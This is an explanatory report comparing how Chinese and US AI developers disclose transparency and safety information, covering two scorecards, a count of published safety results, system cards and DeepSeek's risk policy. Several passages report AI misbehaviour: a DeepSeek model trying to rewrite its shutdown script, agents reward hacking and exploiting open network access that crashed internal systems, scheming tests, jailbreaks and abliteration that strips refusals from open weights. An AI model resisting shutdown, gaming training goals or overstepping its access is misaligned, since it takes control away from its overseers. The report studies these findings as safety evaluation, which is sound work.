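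Most of the points DeepSeek lost on inputs concern where its data came from. It had written that the base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. The scorers gave no point for this because DeepSeek had not explained whether it collected the e-books itself or took them from an existing dataset, or how it obtained all the extra data for R1. It named no company from which it licenses data. It lost another point for not naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages. Someone had asked for the name on DeepSeek's public code page and received no reply. DeepSeek scored for describing what it filters out, such as spam, pornography and personal information, but not on how the filters work.

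DeepSeek wrote that some web pages in its training data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have learned from those models indirectly. This statement is more relevant to the distillation dispute than many of the facts that earned a point. However, DeepSeek's own word is the only evidence that the copying was unintentional.

DeepSeek earned 11 of the 34 points on inputs. The average company earned 9.2, and OpenAI and Anthropic earned at most three each.

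DeepSeek received no credit for its $5.6 million training figure, probably because the indicator covers the full cost of building a model. Wan and colleagues credit only IBM and Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses, with disclosing what their models cost. IBM estimated $10 million for a small Granite model: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Writer's estimate of $7 million to $8 million also included research and development. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and is for V3, whereas the team scored R1. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, the work on R1 would add about $0.3 million by this report's calculation, but the total would still omit the research and the data. If IBM had counted as DeepSeek did, it would have reported between $2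 million and $4 million.

### What the national averages can show

The nine US companies score 43.0 on average and the two Chinese companies 29.0. How much of that gap reflects the country depends on which US firms the Chinese ones are compared with. The averages here are calculated from the published totals.

| Group | Companies | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| All US companies | 9 | 43.0 |
| US companies without IBM | 8 | 36.5 |
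| US companies without IBM and Writer | 7 | 31.4 |
| US companies that wrote no report of their own | 3 | 24.7 |
| Chinese companies | 2 | 29.0 |

IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products and so want to know more about its data and testing. Neither Chinese company is of that type, which is a good reason to compare the scores without IBM and Writer. Leaving them out shrinks the gap from 14 points to 2.4. This comparison also calls for a little caution, because removing the two highest US scores would narrow the gap whatever the reason for removing them.

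The other adjustment is for who wrote the report. The seven companies that wrote their own scored 54.1 on average, and the six that did not scored 25.0 (arithmetic). Writing a report lets a company disclose facts that no search could have found, such as its organisation chart, but companies that decline may also be more secretive to begin with. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or a change log, where writing a report should make no difference. The companies that wrote reports still did better, averaging 4.6 points against 3.5. Both explanations seem to be partly right.

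Whether to adjust for this depends on the question. The raw totals are the right measure of how much the public can find out about a company, and DeepSeek and Alibaba could have written reports. The last two rows of the table are a better guide to whether Chinese firms are more secretive than US firms that treated the index in the same way, and there the Chinese firms score higher. But the US group in that comparison consists of Anthropic, with 46 points, and two companies with 14 each, one of which makes image models, so the group's average is not representative of any of the three.

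With so few companies, chance alone could produce the gap between the two countries' average scores. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 American and Chinese companies, 15 average 29 or less, so a pair picked at random would score as low as DeepSeek and Alibaba, or lower, more than a quarter of the time. The US scores range from 14 to 95, a spread almost six times as large as the gap between the averages.

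DeepSeek and Alibaba may not count as two separate pieces of evidence. They received the same verdict on 88 of the 100 indicators. That figure exaggerates the resemblance, because neither company scored on 65 of the 88 (arithmetic), and any two low-scoring companies will have many such indicators in common. Still, DeepSeek scored on 23 of the 26 indicators on which Alibaba did. Besides being Chinese, both companies released their flagship's weights, serve consumers as well as businesses, and did not write a report. The index can't separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of any of these.

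Wan and colleagues also concede that their data do not yet support detailed comparisons between countries. They add that the whole team works in the United States and that some indicators may be based on a Western model of oversight. Chinese companies may coordinate with their government in ways that the indicators do not capture. This could affect some of the zeros on monitoring after release, but it would not explain the lack of a bug bounty or a promise to researchers, since neither involves the government.

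The scores do support narrower conclusions about what individual firms had published, because these don't depend on an average. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had published test results on their flagship models' risks that met the index's standard, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. DeepSeek had published more about its computing than any US company in the index except IBM and Writer.

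The scores are also getting old. They cover the flagship models that companies chose or were assigned as of May 2025, and no 2026 edition appears to have come out by December 2026. Alibaba's current flagship would lose the point for open weights. Scores can change a lot in a year. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Part of the change came from revised indicators, since 55 were new in 2025 and only nine stayed the same. Some of it came from companies disclosing less. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and OpenAI stopped naming the company whose computers it used.

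### The AI Safety Index

A second scorecard ranks the same companies rather differently. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers, three of them Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai), on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a US non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they liked. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

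| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (of 100) | AI Safety Index, 2026 (of 4.3) | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | B+ | C+ | B- |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | B- | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | B- | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | D | F | C- |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | D- | F | F |
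| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | not scored | 0.88 | D | F | C- |

Among the eight companies that both scorecards cover, DeepSeek drops from fourth on the transparency index to seventh on the AI Safety Index, while Alibaba rises from sixth to fifth. The gap between the countries is also much wider on the AI Safety Index. The five US firms in this table average 33.4 on the transparency index, only 4.4 points above the two Chinese firms. On the AI Safety Index, the same five average 1.78 and the three Chinese firms average 0.74, a difference of about one full letter grade. Nearly all of that difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, since Meta and xAI together average 0.99.

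DeepSeek falls mainly because the kinds of disclosure it does well count for very little here. Even the information sharing area has no indicator for open weights, training data or compute. Two of its ten indicators cover documents describing the model's intended behaviour and the standing instructions the developer gives it. The rest concern incident reports, warnings about extreme risks, lobbying and voluntary commitments. A company can gain credit for reporting to a G7 process, signing the European Union's code of practice, endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence or answering the institute's own survey. Some of these are reasonable signs of openness, but China is not in the G7, and a company's position on banning superintelligence is hardly a measure of its transparency.

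The institute tried to keep its reviewers from judging Chinese companies by American practices. It gave them a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The reviewers seem to have given some credit for regulation, because the institute writes that the Chinese firms' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership. But it describes leaving plans for very advanced AI entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

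Participation mattered here as well, but answering the survey evidently adds little to a firm's score if the firm has little to report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral as the four companies that did not answer. Z.ai did, and the institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers, yet its overall score is only 0.01 above Alibaba's.

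The risk assessment grades are the most likely to mislead. All three Chinese firms received an F because, according to the institute, they, like Mistral, offered little or nothing to assess. An F can therefore mean either a lack of evidence or a bad test. The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

The current harms area depends less on what companies publish about themselves because it includes results from outside safety benchmarks. Alibaba and Z.ai do much better in this area, each with a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google and above Meta and xAI. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected and praised its openness about its models' tendency to act against their developer's intentions. Alibaba had earlier scored zero for risks on the transparency index. Newer evidence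 may explain part of that difference, since the earlier score was for Qwen 3. DeepSeek, with a D-, benefits much less from the inclusion of outside benchmarks.

Outsiders can check the AI Safety Index less thoroughly than the transparency index. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how closely the seven experts agreed on DeepSeek's grade. This makes small changes hard to interpret. DeepSeek fell from a D to an F between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, but the institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, and DeepSeek's V4 came out too late to affect the choice of companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already drawn the main divide between the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all the others, including Meta and xAI. That divide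 is much more stable than the order of the companies below it.

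## Which safety-test results firms publish

Chinese developers got low marks for risk assessment largely because they had published little for the graders to read. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for safety-test results on 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released since 2021, and found results for 31.

### What counts as a result

A published safety result is a specific finding about a named model, such as a developer's report that its model complied with 40 of 500 requests for help with a crime. Another laboratory can put similar requests to the same model and compare the findings. A developer's statement that it tests all its models thoroughly does not count as a result, because it contains no finding to compare.

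SemiAnalysis used about the same standard. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis required a number or a substantive conclusion, and ignored general statements that a firm had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it. DeepSeek's statement that it carries out safety assessments and red-team testing does not qualify. Alibaba's reported filtering of cyberattack data from Qwen4-Max's training would not qualify either, because it is a safeguard rather than a measurement.

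Readers also need to know which model a result refers to. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. But most of the results CAICT reports from its tests are anonymised, according to the newsletter ChinAI, so readers usually can't tell which developer's model had a given problem.

Some safety tests measure how a model behaves, and others measure what it can do. Harmful-output tests measure how often a model supplies something dangerous when asked. Jailbreak tests do the same with prompts written to get round the model's training. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether the model has skills that could cause harm. Loss-of-control tests check whether it tends to deceive testers, hide abilities or take permissions that nobody granted.

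Behavioural tests are less informative when a model's weights are open. Inferential Gap, a newsletter on China and AI, describes a technique called abliteration in *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (2026). The technique needs fairly few resources, and it finds the internal signals behind a model's refusals and suppresses them without retraining. Someone who has done this no longer has to jailbreak the model, so the original's good jailbreak score is little guide to what that person can get out of it. Tests of what the model can do, and of how it behaves after someone has tampered with it, are more useful. The newsletter calls testing a tampered copy best practice for open-weight releases.

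### The SemiAnalysis count

The study covers Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, up to 15 September 2026. The Indian Express gives the main totals, and *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) adds the number of results that came late.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
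| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Of these, published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The rows do not add up exactly. Six of the 31 results appear in neither timing row, perhaps because SemiAnalysis could not date them. Thirteen releases have no matched result but are not among the 813 either, presumably because they came with some safety information that did not meet the definition.

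The 16 late results came a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. Alibaba replaced Qwen3.8-Max as its flagship after about three months, so a 42-day delay can cover nearly half of a model's time as flagship. After almost a year, the developer will often have replaced the model. The result can still help people who run the old weights, but it comes too late for those deciding whether to adopt the model when it is new.

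Antipov reports that only four of the nine documents published on time dealt with behavioural safety, and only three included tests for cyberattack or biological capabilities. Outsiders most need the capability tests because all nine firms release at least some open weights.

The percentages depend heavily on what SemiAnalysis counted as a release. It counted 857 models, of which 741 were product models and 116 were research models, and did not apply a main model's result to other sizes and versions in the same family. A firm that published a test result for its flagship and then released nine smaller versions without separate tests would score 10%, while a firm that did the same testing but released only the flagship would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank firms, because firms name and divide their models differently.

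As a rough illustration, if the releases came in families of ten on average, there would be about 86 families. If each of the nine timely results belonged to a different family, about 10% of families would have had a result at launch, which is ten times the published figure but still low.

The sample also includes models from as early as 2021, before safety reports were common, but this does not explain most of the missing results. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and nearly all date from late 2024 or later, 93% had no published result, compared with 94.9% of the whole sample.

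Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that the study assesses disclosure, not whether companies tested their models internally. The study therefore supports the claim that Chinese firms rarely publish results, but not the much stronger claim that they rarely run tests.

SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, so it is unknown how many times more often US firms publish safety-test results. Its 1.1% figure includes every small and experimental model, so comparing it with the record of American flagships would be unfair. American developers also sell cheaper versions of their main models, and their percentages would fall too if each version needed a separate result.

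According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is the study's most useful finding for a comparison because it concerns the strongest models and so avoids the problem of small variants. It presumably covers DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which all came out before the cut-off. A firm could still have published tests in one or two of the three areas.

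### Six releases compared

The next table lists what the developers of four Chinese and two American releases told the public about their own tests, and when.

| Release | Weights | What the developer made public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Open | Safety tests, including resistance to jailbreaks | About eight months after release |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | No safety tests in the release document | Not applicable |
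| Z.ai GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Promised two weeks after launch | Scores on three cyber benchmarks and a count of real software flaws found | At launch |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Promised eleven days after launch | A cyber test in a controlled setting | At launch |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Closed | A system card on risks, safety tests and safeguards | At release |
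| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Closed | Risk ratings that OpenAI assigned | At launch |

The two Chinese firms that published results at launch both chose cyber tests, and both published in the second half of 2026. Cyber results may be easier for a company to publish because they also help to sell the model. A business that wants to find security flaws in its own software will see a high score as a reason to buy, while few customers would be attracted by a high score for advice on pathogens.

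### DeepSeek's record

DeepSeek has not published more about safety with each new model. It released R1's weights for anyone to download in January 2025. Its main published safety tests of the model appeared eight months later, in September, in the supplement to a *Nature* paper.

DeepSeek's technical papers report that its model had a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* The newsletter fairly complains that DeepSeek buried the figure. But DeepSeek did publish it, even though it made the company's model look worse than its competitors', which is a reason to take it seriously.

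DeepSeek says that a "risk control system" solves the problem. Lingua Sinica doubts this because it got dangerous instructions from the chatbot on DeepSeek's own website, where the system was presumably running. The system also does not come with the downloaded weights, so the result without risk controls is the relevant one for anyone who runs R1 elsewhere.

In the same month as the *Nature* paper, a news outlet citing anonymous sources reported that DeepSeek had also evaluated its models for frontier risks. DeepSeek published no results from that evaluation. If the report was accurate, the company was able to run such tests before it released its next major model.

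DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety evaluations in the release document. It concluded that DeepSeek did not appear to have run any, though it acknowledged that the company might have done so without publishing the results. The document alone does not show whether DeepSeek ran any.

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. It objected that some later model will be, and that a developer needs to find this out before it releases weights it cannot recall. Two models with similar general ability may have learned very different amounts about pathogens or computer intrusion, and nobody can find out without testing both. Tests of the best American models, which V3.2 slightly trailed, could therefore give only some idea of what it could do.

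DeepSeek's long technical report on V4, published in 2026, was open about problems in training. If SemiAnalysis's finding about frontier models is right, the safety results DeepSeek published for V4, if any, did not cover all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment in July 2026 also suggests that V4 changed little. Both are weaker evidence than a direct account of what DeepSeek tested V4 for, and DeepSeek may still have published narrower results.

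### Chinese firms that publish more

Z.ai went further than its Chinese competitors with GLM-5.3, launched on 14 August 2026. Antipov writes that GLM-5.3 came closer than any other model in the SemiAnalysis sample to having a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities.

According to Inferential Gap, GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and confirming software vulnerabilities, and Z.ai said the model had found nearly 2,500 vulnerabilities in real software. On two benchmarks for exploiting vulnerabilities, it did much better than its predecessor but remained well behind Anthropic's Mythos. This is fairly reassuring, because defenders mostly need a model that finds flaws, while attackers also need one that can exploit them.

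Z.ai gave customers of its coding products access to the model first and held back the weights. It planned to have selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then open the API, and release the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and red-teaming. Inferential Gap believes this was the first time a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release for safety reasons. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after putting the model on its own service, close to the two-week gap Z.ai planned, but had not given safety as the reason.

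Two weeks may not have been enough time for the tests. Z.ai's blog post set that period in advance, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to wait until the tests are complete. Inferential Gap prefers the approach of Thinking Machines Lab, a US developer that says its staged releases do not automatically end with the release of weights.

The larger gap is that Z.ai did not say whether it would test a copy of its model that someone had modified to stop refusing harmful requests. On Z.ai's own service, a separate classifier and a program that monitors the model's reasoning look for harmful cyber activity. Downloaded copies have neither, so for those Z.ai relies on extra safety training built into the weights. It acknowledges that no developer can control every later modification. Without a test of a modified copy, its results would cover only the model as Z.ai trained it, not the altered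 versions an attacker could make.

Z.ai briefly published a ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, saying that it listed only those already known. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that the ledger later disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that Chinese laboratories can disclose such findings only as far as the government lets them. The timing is consistent with that interpretation, though Z.ai may have had its own reasons for removing the ledger.

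Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a smaller step in the same direction. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, also reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* at the end of October that Kimi was curbing offensive cyber use. Such a restriction works best on Moonshot's own service, for the same reason that Z.ai's classifier works best on Z.ai's.

Chinese developers also publish evidence about loss of control, but usually in papers about training. Much of it concerns reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developer wanted. Colville found accounts of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) exploiting network access that their test environments had left open, and sometimes crashing the company's internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging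 anyone else's systems.

In a June 2026 paper on coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" but an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal. This is a frank conclusion for a company that sells agents, but it concerns a whole method of training, and a customer choosing a model would want to know how often that model cheats. Such findings appear in engineering papers, so a search of launch announcements and model cards may miss them.

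Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institution, has published the most extensive tests in China. Its report of roughly 100 pages assesses about 20 Chinese and Western models. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, notes that the laboratory's concerns and findings resemble those of Western researchers. The laboratory and Concordia AI also wrote a framework for managing severe risks, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists a companion report that applies the framework to more than 20 models in seven areas of risk.

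This work shows that Chinese researchers have the expertise to run such tests and can publish the results. It does not make the commercial developers more transparent, because a report on other companies' models does not reveal what those companies knew about the models at release.

### System cards in the United States

In the United States, a few large developers publish safety results for some of their models, usually in a system card. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards, model cards or safety reports for some of their major launches.

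The best of this work covers the areas that SemiAnalysis found missing in China. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own and whether they scheme (secretly work against their developer's intentions). It also praised the effort Anthropic put into elicitation, which is getting a model to perform as well as it can during a test. Testers who give up after one simple prompt may report that a model can't do something that a patient attacker could get it to do, so a result is much more informative if the developer explains how hard it tried.

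The institute credited OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad risk assessment. When outsiders test a model before release, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the developer is not the only party that knows the results. But the developer still writes the system card and decides how much of the outsiders' work to include, unless they have agreed otherwise.

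System cards are also hard to compare. There is no widely used standard for documenting dangerous-capability tests, so two companies can test for the same danger with different tasks and different thresholds for concern. If one company reports a low biological risk and another a moderate one, the difference may come from the models or from the tests.

Other American firms publish much less. Google and Meta scored no higher than DeepSeek on risks in the 2025 transparency index. Meta is the most similar to the Chinese firms, because it also let outsiders download the weights of its flagship model, Llama 4, while publishing little about the model's dangers.

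xAI is often the American firm that critics pick for an unflattering comparison. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that all of China's frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI. The risk assessment grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index support this, but Alibaba and Z.ai both scored above xAI overall, so the claim is too strong as a judgement on the companies' safety practices as a whole.

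## Published risk policies and voluntary commitments

A risk policy sets out in advance how a developer will respond to the results of dangerous-capability tests. This should make it harder for the developer to see a worrying score, decide that it is acceptable, and release the model. Anthropic published its first risk policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed within a year. DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on 3 December 2026.

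### What a risk policy contains

A useful risk policy names the dangers that worry the developer and sets a threshold for each. It describes how the developer tests whether a model has reached a threshold and what the developer will do if it has, such as adding safeguards or delaying the launch. It also has to name who decides, because a threshold has little effect if the manager responsible for the launch date can waive it.

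One example of such a policy, hosted on METR's website (METR, 2025), includes outside assessments of models, deadlines for reporting serious incidents and a review of the policy at least once a year. In a revision from November 2025, also on METR's site, the developer compares its test results with a set of risk tiers and checks whether its safeguards are strong enough for the risk it measured. The example is vaguer about publication. It says the policy and summaries of model reports will be published "as necessary", which lets the developer decide when to publish.

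A company that promises to test every model for biological risks can keep that promise without publishing the results, and outsiders then can't tell whether it ran the tests. If it promises to publish the results on release day, anyone can check its website for them. Promising to publish therefore puts a company's reputation at greater risk, and many policies are much more specific about testing than about publication.

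### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek's "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" is 12 pages long, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). By systemic risks, DeepSeek means the large-scale dangers that the most capable general-purpose models might pose. It concentrates on four areas:

- Cyberattacks, which AI could make easier for people with little skill.
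- Chemical and biological risks, such as help with designing or developing a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that changes people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. This includes models that copy or improve themselves.

DeepSeek writes that the danger also depends on how a model tends to behave, which resources it can use and where it runs. A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that does so readily. The company therefore plans to test what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well the safeguards work.

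DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model on its website or through its API and whether to publish the weights, so approval for the website or API does not cover the weights. Exame (2026) quotes DeepSeek as writing that the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

DeepSeek's conditions for releasing a model's weights depend on how the model compares, in each risk area, with the strongest available open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and IT之家 describe three levels.

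| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Carry out a red-line analysis, add safeguards, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show a sufficient safety margin below the red line, record it internally and get the ethics committee's approval |

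A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The red-line analysis estimates how much risk remains after the safeguards and how far that is from the line. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits and writes that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion still at an early stage.

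Before releasing any model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model in all four areas without the filters that protect its own service. IT之家 lists this requirement only under L2, but ChinaTechNews and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) apply it to every model considered for open release. Their version makes more sense, because it is hard to see how DeepSeek could place a model at L1 without first testing it unfiltered.

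DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which came out a week before the policy. ChinaTechNews reports that, in this assessment, the model tried to rewrite a script for shutting it down 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. A company that tested only its hosted service would therefore have underestimated how often the model does this when others run the weights without the filters.

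An AI Technology Ethics Committee oversees the policy and approves any release of weights at L2 or L3. According to Yicai Global, it has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts if it thinks they are needed. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases. This rule is sensible, but the committee that gives final approval includes product staff, who presumably have an interest in launching.

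If DeepSeek judges a risk unacceptable, it can suspend the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. It will review its risk management policy at least once a year and update it when regulation changes significantly, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

DeepSeek's most important promise for transparency is to explain, in the model card of every future release, which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. This comes from ChinaTechNews, a small site that wrongly places DeepSeek in Beijing, so it deserves a little caution. If the report is right, DeepSeek has not promised to publish the test scores behind these explanations.

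### An imaginary model at the three levels

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and scores it and its strongest competitors from 0 to 100 in each risk area. The numbers are invented, and a real assessment would also involve judgements that don't fit on such a scale.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 62 | L2 |
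| Chemical and biological | 50 | 70 | 40 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 66 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 60 | 35 | L1 |
| Average | 52.5 | 68.75 | 50.75 | Not used |

DeepSeek judges each area separately, and the new model is at L3 for manipulation. On average, the model is slightly weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so DeepSeek could release the weights under the L1 rules if it went by the average.

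DeepSeek might still offer the model on its website, where it can filter answers and block accounts. To release the weights, it would have to show that the remaining risk of manipulation was far enough below the red line without the website's filters.

If the margin were too small, DeepSeek could train the model to be less persuasive. If the manipulation score then fell to 58, the model would be at L2 for both manipulation and cyberattacks. DeepSeek would still need a red-line analysis, safeguards and the committee's approval. It would also have to consider a phased release, such as giving the weights to selected security researchers first.

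DeepSeek could also wait without changing the model. Suppose six months later the closed models have improved, and a competitor has released an open-weight model that scores 70 for both cyberattacks and manipulation. DeepSeek's model is now at L1 in every area. The company could release it after the ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis, even though it is just as persuasive as it was when the policy held it back.

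### What an outsider could verify

Outsiders can easily check whether the next model card contains the promised statement. They can also roughly estimate a released model's level by running the same tests on it and on other open models. Their estimate may differ from DeepSeek's because they may choose different tests and because the company relies on expert judgement.

Comparisons with closed models are harder for both DeepSeek and outsiders. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Fable with more safeguards than Claude Mythos. If DeepSeek tests such a model through the ordinary API, the safeguards will hide some of its capabilities and make its score too low, so DeepSeek's own model will reach L3 sooner. If DeepSeek uses scores that the American developer obtained without safeguards, L3 will be harder to reach. The choice of method could determine whether a model needs a documented safety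 margin, and readers of a model card would not know which method DeepSeek had used unless it disclosed this.

For outsiders, the internally documented safety margin is the weakest part of the policy. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models. The public would not see whether DeepSeek had written a careful analysis or filled in a one-page form. The record still has some value, because employees could cite it when arguing about a release and a regulator could later ask for it.

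Outsiders will also have trouble telling when the policy has stopped a release. If DeepSeek withholds a model's weights, it may have found a serious danger or it may want to sell access. Outsiders already face this problem with Alibaba, which withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max without explaining why.

DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework, and the accounts by Yicai Global and ChinaTechNews mention no law requiring it. The ethics committee likely does have a legal background, since China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science and technology also call for committees of at least seven people. DeepSeek may have set up one committee to meet both those rules and its own policy. This would give the committee some legal basis, but it would not make the conditions for L2 and L3 legal requirements.

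### The American policies

In their policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly set thresholds by describing what a model could do. A typical threshold is that a model could give someone without expert training real help in making a biological weapon. The next table compares what the three companies and DeepSeek promise in their policies to disclose.

| Developer | Version | Thresholds | What the developer promises to disclose |
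|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | December 2026 | Comparison with other models, plus red lines | The risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing each model |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Descriptions of "High" and "Critical" abilities | The scope of its tests, results in each risk area and reasons for releasing the model |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Descriptions of dangerous abilities | Reports on risk and a roadmap of planned safeguards |
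| Google | September 2025 | Descriptions of "critical capability levels" | Information for governments if a model poses a serious public danger without adequate safeguards |

OpenAI makes the clearest promise to publish results, although it may shorten or redact them to protect safety or its intellectual property. In this version of its policy, it tracks biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and the ability of AI to improve itself. It no longer lists persuasion, while DeepSeek and Google both include harmful manipulation. When a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release, and at "Critical" it also requires them during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides.

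Google's promise in the table is narrower because it concerns what the company aims to tell governments. Google also publishes model cards and safety reports, but it could drop that practice more easily than a commitment.

Anthropic's policy changed the most. The company used to promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. In the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It also made risk reports and safety roadmaps a central part of the policy. Readers may therefore learn more about how Anthropic judges its risks but have less assurance that it will pause development when those risks are high.

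The company can still choose to delay training. It postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for work on safeguards. OpenAI wrote in November that it, too, had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. These delays are better evidence of how the companies behave than a promise would be, but they don't oblige either company to delay again.

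xAI (2025) uses numerical thresholds for two broad categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. In the version dated 20 August 2025, it requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. It also requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark. Numbers make a policy easier to check, at least when the test is public, but they don't make it strict. A model that lied 49% of the time on MASK would pass. xAI also describes these thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so even a precise figure may not bind it.

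### Relative and absolute thresholds

The best argument for DeepSeek's relative thresholds is that they measure how much danger a new release adds. If attackers can already download a model that is better at finding security flaws, a weaker one helps them little. With a relative threshold, the developer also doesn't have to quantify how much hacking ability is too much, which nobody has done convincingly.

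The main weakness is that the threshold rises whenever any company releases a more capable open-weight model, including a company with no risk policy. If that model is already dangerous, DeepSeek can release a slightly less capable one under the L1 rules, which do not require a red-line analysis. The second model may still add to the danger, for instance by being cheaper to run or easier to modify. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring a red-line analysis whenever a model passes a fixed level of ability.

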